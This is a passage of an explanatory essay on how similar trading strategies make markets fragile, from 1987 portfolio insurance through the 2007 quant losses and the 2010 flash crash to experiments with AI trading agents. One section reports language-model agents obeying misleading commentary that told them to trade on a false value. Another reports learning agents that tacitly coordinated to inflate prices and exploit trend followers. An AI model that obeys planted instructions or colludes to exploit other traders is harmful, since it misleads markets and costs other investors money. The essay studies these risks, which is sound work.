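| Standard view | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Money flows into the whole market | 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Pace of trading | about 27 | 0.52 | 1.5 |

At the actual pace of selling, the gain equals the share of the fall that the sales explain. Without the insurers' sales, prices would have fallen by about 31 per cent on the standard view, 29 per cent on the middle estimate, and 15 per cent on Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate.

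If the gain would have been 1.5, the clients and managers who sold less than their models required may have prevented a worse crash. By the other two estimates, their restraint mattered much less.

Leland gave Congress a similar figure in July 1987, before the crash. He said that a one-day fall of 100 points in the Dow, then about 4 per cent, could require $4 billion of insurance sales. He expected insurers to spread these over two or three days, and thought they might make up 3 or 4 per cent of trading in shares and derivatives. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that $4 billion of sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4 per cent, a gain just below one, given that month's volume and volatility. The SEC's staff also described a possible meltdown in a study published months before the crash, but considered it remote. The figures needed to see the danger were available, but they looked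 harmless to anyone who believed that sales of this size would barely move prices.

Including the sales that traders expected does not resolve the disagreement either. If traders had lowered prices in advance to allow for all $25 billion of sales that the Brady Commission thought the models required, the fall would have been about 1 per cent on the standard view, 6 per cent on the middle estimate and 28 per cent on the pace-of-trading formula. Economists can therefore agree on how much the insurers sold and still had to sell, but disagree about whether those sales caused the crash.

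### The dispute with Bruce Jacobs

People were still arguing about this question in 2000. *The World According to Bruce Jacobs* (Kolman, 2000) is an interview with a fund manager who had criticised portfolio insurance since the 1980s and had just published a book about it. Jacobs dismissed the claim that the insurers' sales were too small to explain the crash, calling it an alibi. He pointed out that those sales made up about 40 per cent of futures volume on 19 October and about 20 per cent of large traders' share sales. The insurers also sold 16 times as many futures as they bought.

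These figures are compatible with Leland and Rubinstein's 0.2 per cent. Most shares do not change hands on any given day, so sales that are tiny compared with the market's total value can still be a large part of the day's trading. Market value is the better measure if investors everywhere are ready to buy as soon as prices dip, but trading volume is better if only people already active in the market can respond in time. The Brady Commission's finding that bargain hunters needed time supports Jacobs's use of trading volume for a crash that took four days.

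Some of his other claims were too strong. He said the insurers' programmes would have needed at least four days' worth of trading volume, but the commission's figure of $25 billion is only slightly more than one normal day's trading in shares and futures.

Jacobs had a stronger answer to Leland's point that shares had also crashed in 1929, when portfolio insurance did not exist. He replied that lenders had forced investors to sell shares bought with borrowed money, and that these sales were similar in size to the insurers' in 1987. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, the forced sales of 1929 were about twice as large relative to the market's value and four times as large relative to daily trading. But prices fell less in 1929 than in 1987, so the size of the sales cannot fully explain how far prices fell.

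Jacobs and Rubinstein met that April at a round table published in Derivatives Strategy's *Hall of Fame 2000* (2000). Rubinstein recalled that when he and Leland first discussed the idea in 1976, one of them asked what would happen if everybody wanted to do it. They expected this to make markets more volatile, which he did not consider necessarily bad, but he had not thought it would lead to a crash. He also said they had seriously considered publishing their planned futures trades in the Wall Street Journal, but decided against it because they feared people would blame the announcement for any later price move. William Brodsky, who was president of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 1987, told the round table that it was "just not correct" to call portfolio insurance the cause of the decline.

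Rubinstein, one of the two inventors of portfolio insurance, estimated in 1988 that insurers accounted for perhaps 12 per cent of the net selling on 19 October, and thought this was unlikely to be substantial. *The Marketing of Portfolio Insurance and the Magnification of Market Risk* (Jacobs, 2001) quotes him as conceding in 1999 that the insured portfolios had become too large for their managers to sell enough futures in time. It also quotes Leland, the other inventor, as saying in 1997, "We had something to do with the crash's magnitude."

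Nearly everyone in this argument had an interest in the answer. Leland and Rubinstein sold portfolio insurance, Miller chaired the futures exchange's inquiry into the crash, and Brodsky ran that exchange. On the other side, Kyle worked for the Brady Commission, whose explanation his estimates support, and Jacobs had a book to promote. Leland's concession deserves some weight because it went against his interest, but his phrase "something to do with" is consistent with a gain of either 0.1 or 0.5.

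## When do similar strategies make a market fragile?

Portfolio insurers managed a small part of the US stock market, but in October 1987 they sold on the same days. When many investors trade for unrelated reasons, their purchases and sales largely cancel out. If their reasons overlap even slightly, much less cancels out, and adding more investors of the same kind barely helps.

### Why a thousand traders can count as ten

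Suppose that N traders each buy or sell some amount. Each trader's action has a variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' actions. It is 0 if their actions are unrelated and 1 if they always do the same thing. The variance of the average action is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different traders, then dividing by N². As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change, so the variance of the traders' average never falls below ρσ², however many traders there are.

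The effective number of decision-makers is the number of independent traders whose average would vary as much as the group's. The average of M independent traders has a variance of σ²/M. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to 1,000 traders who each buy or sell $10 million of shares with equal probability. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between purchases and sales, a rough guide to how much others have to absorb.

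| Correlation | Chance that two traders make the same choice (per cent) | Effective number of decision-makers | Typical imbalance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 91 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, two traders agree 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, a difference neither would probably notice. Yet among a thousand such traders, the imbalance between buying and selling is typically ten times as large as it would be if they were independent. Increasing the number of traders from a thousand to a million raises the effective number of independent traders only from 9.9 to just under 10. The same arithmetic applies whether the traders are people, funds or AI agents.

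### What a crash needs besides correlation

The formula gives the size of the imbalance but doesn't show whether the trades push prices further in the direction they are already going. Similar strategies can cause a crash only if a signal reaches many traders at once, a rule makes them buy when the price rises and sell when it falls, and they sell more than buyers can absorb near the current price.

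The price is the most common shared signal, because everyone can see it. But a shared signal alone does little harm. If a thousand investors read the same bad company report and each sells once, the price drops to a new level and stays there, as it should. A feedback loop starts only if the drop makes them sell again.

Investors who all buy when prices fall make a market less fragile, even if they are exact copies of one another. In Pritsker's formula, the price falls by shock / (K − h), where K is the number of shares value investors buy for each dollar the price falls and h is the number hedgers sell. In an invented example, someone has to sell 12 million shares, K is 5 million and h is 2 million, so the price falls by 12/3, or $4. Doubling the number of value investors, all following the same rule, reduces the fall to $1.50, while doubling the number of hedgers instead increases it to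 $12.

Identical value investors have an effective number of one, but they still make the market steadier. The risk is instead that they all misjudge what shares are worth and hold the price at the wrong level. They also steady the market only while they can afford to keep buying. In August 2007, a group of funds whose trading often steadied prices had to reverse their trades.

### August 2007: funds that did not know they were a crowd

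In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses while the stock market seemed calm. These "quantitative" funds chose shares with statistical models. They were also market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold an equal amount of others short (selling borrowed shares to buy them back later), so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, the first two days of heavy losses.

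The funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It trades against price movements and earns money when they reverse.

Many funds magnified their returns by borrowing. A fund's leverage is the total value of the shares it has bought and sold short, divided by its own capital. At 8:1, a fund with $25 million of capital can buy $100 million of shares and sell another $100 million short. The table gives the simulated returns in per cent.

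| Day | At 2:1 leverage | At 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16 | −4.64 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83 | −11.33 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92 | +23.67 |

With 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept its positions unchanged would have ended the week 1.7 per cent down. If the fund had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have missed half of Friday's recovery and ended the week about 14 per cent down.

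Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed its positions, possibly to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. The other funds lost money and cut their own positions, some by choice and others because they had reached their lenders' limits. These trades moved prices further in the same directions.

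Leverage made this response steep. If every share moves 1 per cent against a fund with 8:1 leverage, the fund loses 8 per cent of its capital and has to cut its positions by about 8 per cent to get back to 8:1. In 1987 the typical insurer sold 2 per cent of an insured portfolio after a 1 per cent fall. A market-neutral fund with a fixed leverage limit can therefore respond four times as steeply as a portfolio insurer, even if its strategy is to buy whatever has fallen.

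The funds' strategies overlapped without any agreement between them because they looked for patterns in the same historical data and tended to find the same ones, such as cheap shares doing better than expensive ones. Many also used the same few commercial risk models to build their portfolios. The strategies had become popular, with more than $160 billion in the two relevant categories of hedge fund at the start of 2007. This popularity made them less profitable, and funds borrowed more to make up for it. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match what the simulated strategy earned at 2:1 in 1998.

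There was also a crisis in August 1998. Russia defaulted on its bonds, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse, yet the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. Less money followed such strategies then, funds probably borrowed less, and fewer firms traded both bonds and shares. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but each makes forced selling smaller or less likely to spread.

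Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for more direct traces of the selling in a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They ranked 1,500 shares by five standard measures that quantitative funds use, such as price relative to book value. If funds were selling portfolios built on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares at the top and bottom of the rankings. Before July, the rankings had never explained more than 5 per cent of the differences in trading volume between shares, but in early August they explained more than 10 per cent.

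Prices recorded every five minutes pointed to a short burst of selling on 1 August, between 10.45 and 11.30 a.m., and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August. Losses grew much heavier on Wednesday 8 August, and Khandani and Lo suspect that some of the usual buyers withdrew that day. Some hedge funds regularly bought shares that had just dipped and sold them minutes later. Unlike the specialists on the New York exchange, they had no duty to keep trading when it became unprofitable. A simulation of this strategy lost money on every trading day from 6 to 13 August, with the largest loss on 8 August.

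Investors who could wait did very well. The daily version of the strategy, using positions chosen on 8 August, lost 4 per cent on the first day but was up 8 per cent after five days. At 8:1 leverage, that first day would have cost 16 per cent of the fund's capital, so few of the funds that understood the opportunity could take it.

Khandani and Lo stress that all this evidence is indirect, because they had only prices, trading volumes and simulations. Still, the rapid recovery makes forced selling a better explanation than news about the companies. The recovery also came before the funds could have rebuilt their capital, which suggests that the forced selling had ended or that investors outside this group of funds had started buying.

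### 6 May 2010: buyers with the same small limits

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion of market value. The best data come from the market for E-mini futures, small contracts on the S&P 500 that trade only electronically. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every trade in that market.

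According to a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, at 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The computer program that placed the orders was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts. These accounts had done about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash, which made the market look able to absorb a lot of selling. But their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts in either direction. Another 179 accounts, slower dealers classed as market makers, never held more than about 2,000 contracts between them.

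So the fast traders and market makers together could hold perhaps 6,000 contracts. While prices were falling, investors who wanted to get out of the market sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, and those who wanted to get in bought about 50,000 more than they sold. The difference of 34,000 was more than five times what the two groups would hold. Most of it went to a varied group of other traders, who would buy only at lower prices.

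The fast traders had similar limits, so they reached them at about the same time and began to sell to one another. In 14 seconds just before the lowest point, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while their combined position changed by only 200. Even on an ordinary day, they tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling.

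These resales were a problem because, as CNNMoney describes, the mutual fund group's program placed more sell orders as trading volume rose. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to n trades within the minute, counting the original sale and every resale. The program then sells another 0.09n contracts in the next minute, so 0.09n is a feedback gain. The gain reaches one when n is about 11. This simplified illustration shows that a feedback loop can run through volume as well as price.

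By 2.45 p.m. the futures had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buy orders left on the exchange's books covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the amount at the start of the day. After a five-second halt in futures trading, buyers came back and the price rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As the price fell, these firms managed their positions almost exactly as they had on the three previous days, but this behavior became harmful when a very large order arrived. Other researchers have not been able to check this result because the CFTC later closed academic access to the data.

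Prices recovered quickly in August 2007 and May 2010, whereas most of the 1987 fall lasted at least until the end of that year. The two later episodes are therefore good evidence that similar strategies can push prices far from fair value for minutes or days, but weaker evidence that such strategies can cause a lasting fall.

### When each firm's safety adds to everyone's danger

Economists have found the same problem in banking, where the usual advice is to spread investments widely. Banks that do this in similar ways end up exposed to the same losses. Wagner, in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010), shows that diversifying lowers each institution's risk of failure but makes it more likely that many fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) studies the conflict between the investments that suit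 each bank and those that best protect the banking system.

An invented example with two banks and two investments shows how this happens. Each investment has a 90 per cent chance of no loss, an 8 per cent chance of losing $15 million and a 2 per cent chance of losing $30 million, and the two investments' results are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than $10 million.

| | Each bank holds a different investment | Each bank holds half of both |
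|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails (per cent) | 10 | 4.6 |
| Chance that both banks fail (per cent) | 1 | 4.6 |

A bank that holds half of each investment survives a single $15 million loss, because its share is $7.5 million. It fails if one investment loses $30 million or both lose $15 million, and then the other bank fails too. Diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half, but makes it almost five times as likely that both banks will fail.

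In this example, separate investments are better if a double failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one. A double failure could do that much damage because nobody would be left to lend to the failed banks' customers or buy their assets. Wagner finds that the best amount of diversification can be very low when joint failures do this extra damage. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) explains that this leaves regulators with a dilemma, because making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

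Limits on risk can have the same effect. Suppose a fund must keep the daily standard deviation of its portfolio's value at or below $1 million. When share prices move by 1 per cent on a typical day, it can hold $100 million of shares. If typical movements double to 2 per cent, it has to sell half of them. One fund can do this without affecting anyone else, but a hundred funds with the same limit have to sell $5 billion together. Their sales make prices move even more, so they have to sell again. Khandani and Lo describe the funds' decision to cut risk in August 2007 as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

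Funds with different limits would not all have to sell at the same point. Similarly, in Frey and Stremme's model, portfolio insurers raise volatility less when their floors and end dates differ. But a fund has little reason to choose a limit just to differ from the others, because it alone would bear the disadvantage of a less suitable limit, while all investors would share the benefit of a steadier market.

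### Similarity that nobody could see

In 1987 traders knew that portfolio insurers would sell if prices fell, but not exactly how much. The funds of August 2007 lacked more basic information, since each knew its own positions but not how many others held the same ones. Khandani and Lo list this general lack of awareness among the likely reasons the losses were so large. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves of that size should practically never happen, so the estimates behind them had almost certainly failed to account for how many funds held the same positions.

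Past trading would have given only a partial warning. Funds with the same positions show correlated returns, and the correlations between different types of hedge fund had been rising. But a shared loss limit triggers no trades until a loss reaches it, so two funds could have traded quite differently for years and still have had to sell the same shares at the same time.

Even afterwards, it was hard to tell who had understood what was happening. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals in the affected markets already knew what had happened. A year later, Khandani and Lo thought that even the people directly involved might not have been fully aware of what was happening.

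## Do AI trading agents act alike, and what does that do to a market?

Managers of quantitative funds discovered how similar their funds were only in August 2007, when the funds all lost money in the same week. Researchers can compare AI agents before a crisis by putting different models in the same situation and recording what each one buys or sells. They have mostly tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments and simulated markets, because no public data show which real trades come from which algorithm.

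### Comparing the trades of different models

Good traders often have good reason to make the same trade. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, they should all buy, and their purchases help correct the price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. If the remainders are correlated across agents, adding more agents does not cancel them out, as with the 1,000 traders in the earlier example.

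Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap between price and value, and kept the part of each order that the line did not explain. They then measured how closely these remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

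The match was closer in pairs of more capable models. The researchers measured capability with two non-trading benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes between two models' answers. Together, capability and whether the same company had made both models explained 58 per cent of the differences between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 48 per cent using Chatbot Arena. Sharing a company had no significant effect of its own.

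The correlation was also high. One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. In this part of their trading, averaging over an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics make it appear. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data, yet an ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers. Random errors lower a measured correlation, so capable models could seem more alike because they are more consistent. Fitting a straight line can also create a correlation. If every model less than doubles its order when the gap doubles, the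 errors from the line follow a similar pattern for all of them.

The result about companies is weaker still. An appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to show that sharing a company makes no difference. Ross and colleagues cite a much larger study of more than 350 language models, in which Kim and others found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. (Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time.) Kim and others attributed this agreement to shared architectures. Ross and colleagues also cite Goel and others, who found that more capable models make the same mistakes more often, which supports the main result of Ross and colleagues.

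Other measurements come closer to trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a survey of the weaknesses of trading agents, summarise three of them:

- McClellan found that share-price predictions by eight language models tended to move together.
- Apte found that agents given the same prompt, or written instructions, concentrated on the same actions.
- Begin and colleagues found that ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68.

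Developers had tuned the models in the last study to give answers that people prefer. Ross and colleagues suggest this kind of tuning and overlapping training data as possible reasons why capable models from different companies converge, but they did not test either explanation.

Some of this correlation may be harmless. Two agents that react sensibly to the same analyst's report will have correlated remainders, even if the report is right. Researchers have to let the agents trade to find out whether the correlation harms a market.

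### Markets with more AI traders

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one stock for 100 rounds. The stock was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Each AI agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the stock's value. The agents traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell in proportion to the average order.

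The price stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced more of the noise traders, and this held for all three AI models tested. The models differed mainly in how many shares they ordered for each dollar of mispricing, and those that ordered the most left the smallest pricing errors. With accurate information, then, the agents behaved like the value investors in Pritsker's model, who steady a market even if they are identical.

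In the next experiment, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the pieces were vague and conflicting, and the agents still traded well. In the other, all eight said that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that accepts the commentary will value the share at about $92 to $96 and sell when it should buy.

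The average pricing error now rose with the proportion of AI agents. When they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The table shows the results for markets with only AI agents. (The Gemini model was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the first experiment and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the second.)

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Remaining pricing error with accurate information ($) | Orders in the right direction with misleading commentary (per cent) |
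|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42 |

With the vague commentary, all three models placed every order in the right direction. With the misleading commentary, Haiku did little better than chance and Sonnet did worse. Even the correct orders may not reflect good judgement. After the true value dropped to $90, an agent that wrongly valued the share at $70 would still have been right to sell at any price above $90.

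Sonnet is the most capable of the three, which fits the paper's title. But a more capable model may just follow written instructions more faithfully, and this commentary contained instructions. The experiment therefore does not distinguish between agents believing the same false claim and agents obeying the same order. It also gave the agents no reason to doubt the commentary and no way to check it, whereas real investors would see conflicting reports.

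Volatility rose with the proportion of AI agents even when the commentary was vague. Higher volatility alone is not a sign of harm, because a price that promptly follows the true value from $100 to $120 moves more sharply than one that lags behind.

Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues expect that mixing models would remove errors specific to one model but not those caused by shared circumstances. The most important shared circumstance in their simulations was that all the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. The market makers of May 2010 had a similar problem when they all reached their limits together. No trader in the simulation had both independent information and the money to bet against the agents. Ross and colleagues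 ran the misleading condition only three times for each setting.

The agents in the simulation sold because they all had the same wrong idea of what the share was worth. None had a rule to sell when the price fell, so the simulation does not test the mechanism of 1987. In Gennotte and Leland's model, however, a drop in everyone's estimate of the share's value turns modest forced sales into a crash. The simulation shows that AI agents can lower their estimates together on poor evidence, but not that a falling price would make them do it.

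### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used AI agents to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white or blue, which points to the right value 70 per cent of the time. One trader at a time buys, sells or does nothing. Everyone sees the decision, and a computerised dealer adjusts the price.

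Before seeing the signal, the traders say what they would do if it were white and if it were blue. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue. A trader who would trade in the direction most earlier traders chose, whatever the signal, is herding.

In one version of the experiment, the dealer knows that traders have real information, so the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed. Traders then do best by always following their own private signals. In the other version, the dealer thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that anything has happened to the asset's value. The price therefore responds too slowly to trades, and following the crowd can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented results for each of the four language models in June, under the same title. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed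 the private signal.

| | Professionals | AI average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer sure there is information | 46 | 61 | 71 | 37 | 98 | 38 |
| Dealer doubts there is information | 51 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |

None of the AI agents herded in either version, but the professionals herded in only about 5 per cent of decisions in the first version and 6 per cent in the second. Most of the gap between 51 and 97 per cent comes from professionals who ignored a signal in other ways, for example by not trading. The models behind the AI average also differed widely, and in the first version two of the four followed their signals less often than the professionals did.

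The agents avoided herding partly because they mistakenly relied on their own signals and ignored what earlier trades implied. In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and once done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a white signal made the asset worth 70 and a blue one 30, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But each earlier purchase also suggests that someone saw a white signal, which multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 7/3. Three more purchases than sales bring those odds to nearly 13 to one. A blue signal then cuts them to a little over five to one, which still makes the asset worth more than 80, so the agent should have bought at 62 whichever signal it saw.

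Here "rational" means that an agent followed its private signal, whether or not that was the best use of what it knew. Following the signal by mistake may even make a market more stable, because each trade then reveals a new piece of information.

Herding in this sense is also different from acting alike. Every trader in the experiment had a separate signal, and Hansen and Lee deliberately left aside the risk that many firms use the same model. If 1,000 agents all received the same public news, followed it 97 per cent of the time and otherwise did the opposite, any two of them would make the same trade about 94 per cent of the time. Together they would count as barely more than one independent trader, even though none had copied another. Following one's own signal prevents herding when signals are private, but it produces nearly identical trades when the signal is shared. This may be what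 happened with the misleading commentary.

Liu raised a similar objection in *AI and Financial Stability*, when discussing the paper at a conference. Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what would count as an agent's private signal in a real market. The professionals also took part before 2009, and people may trade differently now. Lee seems to share the wider concern, since Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a shared model as a common risk that adding more agents does not remove.

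### How instructions change the result

Hansen and Lee then gave the agents extra guidance on how to make the most profitable decisions, as a financial firm probably would. In the 2025 paper, they described the guided agents as still reluctant to herd. But in the results they presented in 2026, guided agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the version where herding could be profitable, compared with none before the guidance. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that wants profits therefore has a reason to give instructions that make its agents follow earlier trades.

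Smaller changes in wording also mattered. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents followed their signals 99 per cent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the rate fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the opposite of what both signals implied. The usual associations of red and green seem to have outweighed the written instructions. If many agents share such a habit, an oddly worded announcement could mislead them all at once, and ordinary tests would not reveal the problem beforehand.

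The agents' assigned roles also affected how often they followed their signals. Those told to act as a human did so in 90 per cent of decisions and those told to act as a robo-adviser, an automated investment service, in 54 per cent, but none of the agents herded.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI agents in a simulated market respond strongly when researchers tell all of them to give less weight to recent price trends and more to the asset's constant underlying value. It proposes using such prompts to prevent bubbles. The same sensitivity is a danger if a popular prompt encourages agents to follow trends, because a firm or software provider can instantly change the behaviour of every agent that uses its prompt. In 1987, by contrast, clients and managers could each decide to sell less than their model required, and many did.

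These results make it hard to say whether AI agents in general herd more or less than people, because the answer depends on the kind of AI, the model, the prompt and the information. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a comparison in which simulated investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated better, but they often all withdrew too early.

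### Agents that learn to exploit trend followers

An agent that learns by trial and error may also discover how to profit from other traders' rules. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes two sets of simulations that he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The agents used Q-learning, not language models. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each market condition, and updates it after each action based on what it earned. Over time it experiments less and relies more on what has worked.

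In the first set, several agents knew something about an asset's value and could trade on it. If they all bought heavily, the price would adjust at once and leave little profit for any of them. Without exchanging messages, they learned to hold back, and so earned more than competing traders would. When prices contained little random noise, agents could tell from an unusually large price move that someone had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of noise, the agents held back because they had learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both, the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

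The second set is closer to 1987 because it includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as portfolio insurers did. The AI agents in this set could also plan, taking into account how today's trades would change tomorrow's market. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that when there was enough feedback trading, these agents learned to push prices too far and then profit from the reversal.

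For example, suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The agents buy until the price reaches $115. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $120. The agents sell to them, and the price drops back to $110. The agents make a profit, and the trend followers who bought near the top lose money. After bad news, the agents can do the reverse by selling first, waiting for the trend followers to sell, and buying back at the bottom.

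This strategy is hard for a group to sustain. Once the price is at $120, each agent does best by selling before the others, which would end the bubble early. If an agent abandons the strategy before a bubble has formed, the others have few ways to punish it. The simulated agents overcame both problems with rules that depended on prices reaching certain levels. They did not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

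The basic idea is older than AI. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues in which well-informed speculators buy on good news partly because they expect trend followers to buy after them. This drives the price further from its true value instead of correcting it. Successful investors such as George Soros inspired the model. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for learning agents, so the effect does not depend on one team's simulations.

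The Brady Commission thought that some traders did something similar in October 1987, when they sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. Those traders understood the insurers' rule and could predict the sales it would cause. The simulated agents found a profitable pattern without needing to understand why it worked, so their owners might not know that the agents were exploiting anyone. The commission also described no coordination among the early sellers. Traders who each try to sell first mainly make the fall come sooner, but agents that have learned to act together can push the price further. In the simulations the price then returns to the true value, whereas most of the 1987 fall was not reversed in the months after the crash.

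The trading records from 1987 only partly support the commission's claim. The simulations can't settle it because they show only that selling ahead of feedback traders can be profitable, not how many people did it that October.

Goldstein argues that results from such simulations should carry over to real markets, because being in a laboratory does not change how an algorithm behaves. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but a real market may differ from the simulated one. The simulated trend followers give the agents the same opportunity again and again. Real investors who kept losing money this way might change or abandon their rule, and other traders might bet against the bubble with more money than the simulation allows.

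The work still adds a danger that correlation between agents does not capture. Suppose many AI agents, or people, follow a rule to sell when prices fall. Traders with different and more sophisticated strategies would normally buy from them. But if those traders can earn more by selling first, they join the sellers for a while, and the market loses buyers when they are most needed. Variety among agents would not prevent this, because the harm comes from a minority that behaves differently from the rest.

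### How far AI agents trade with real money

AI agents already trade with real money, but public figures cover only part of the market. Wang and Saxena report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers could let an agent trade options as well. Another broker, tastytrade, lets agents connect and trade options on shares, indexes and futures. Companies such as Composer and RockAlpha also offer AI trading with real money.

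The number of accounts does not show how much money they hold or how often they trade. If each of the 150,000 accounts held $10,000, an invented figure, they would hold $1.5 billion in total. That is a fortieth of the lowest estimate of the assets under portfolio insurance in 1987, and the US stock market has grown many times larger since. With that much money, the agents could hardly move the whole market by selling together, although they might move the price of a small company's shares.

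Hedge funds and banks could matter much more, but their trading systems are secret. Computer programs have placed orders for decades, so the amount of automated trading does not show how much of it comes from AI agents that choose their own trades.

AI trading agents may well resemble one another. Of 15 published academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 used models from the same family. The most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Hobbyists who build their own agents tend to rely on the same few free sources of data. Some post their profits online but do not reveal how their agents work. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot yet measure in real markets the correlations they have found in experiments.

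## Do circuit breakers stop a crash?

When a circuit breaker is triggered, exchanges stop trading for everyone, whether they are people, funds or AI agents. The trigger is a set movement in prices, so nobody has to know which traders resemble one another. The Brady Commission recommended such halts in January 1988, and US markets introduced them that October. Economists still disagree about whether halts calm investors or frighten them.

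### Why stop a falling market?

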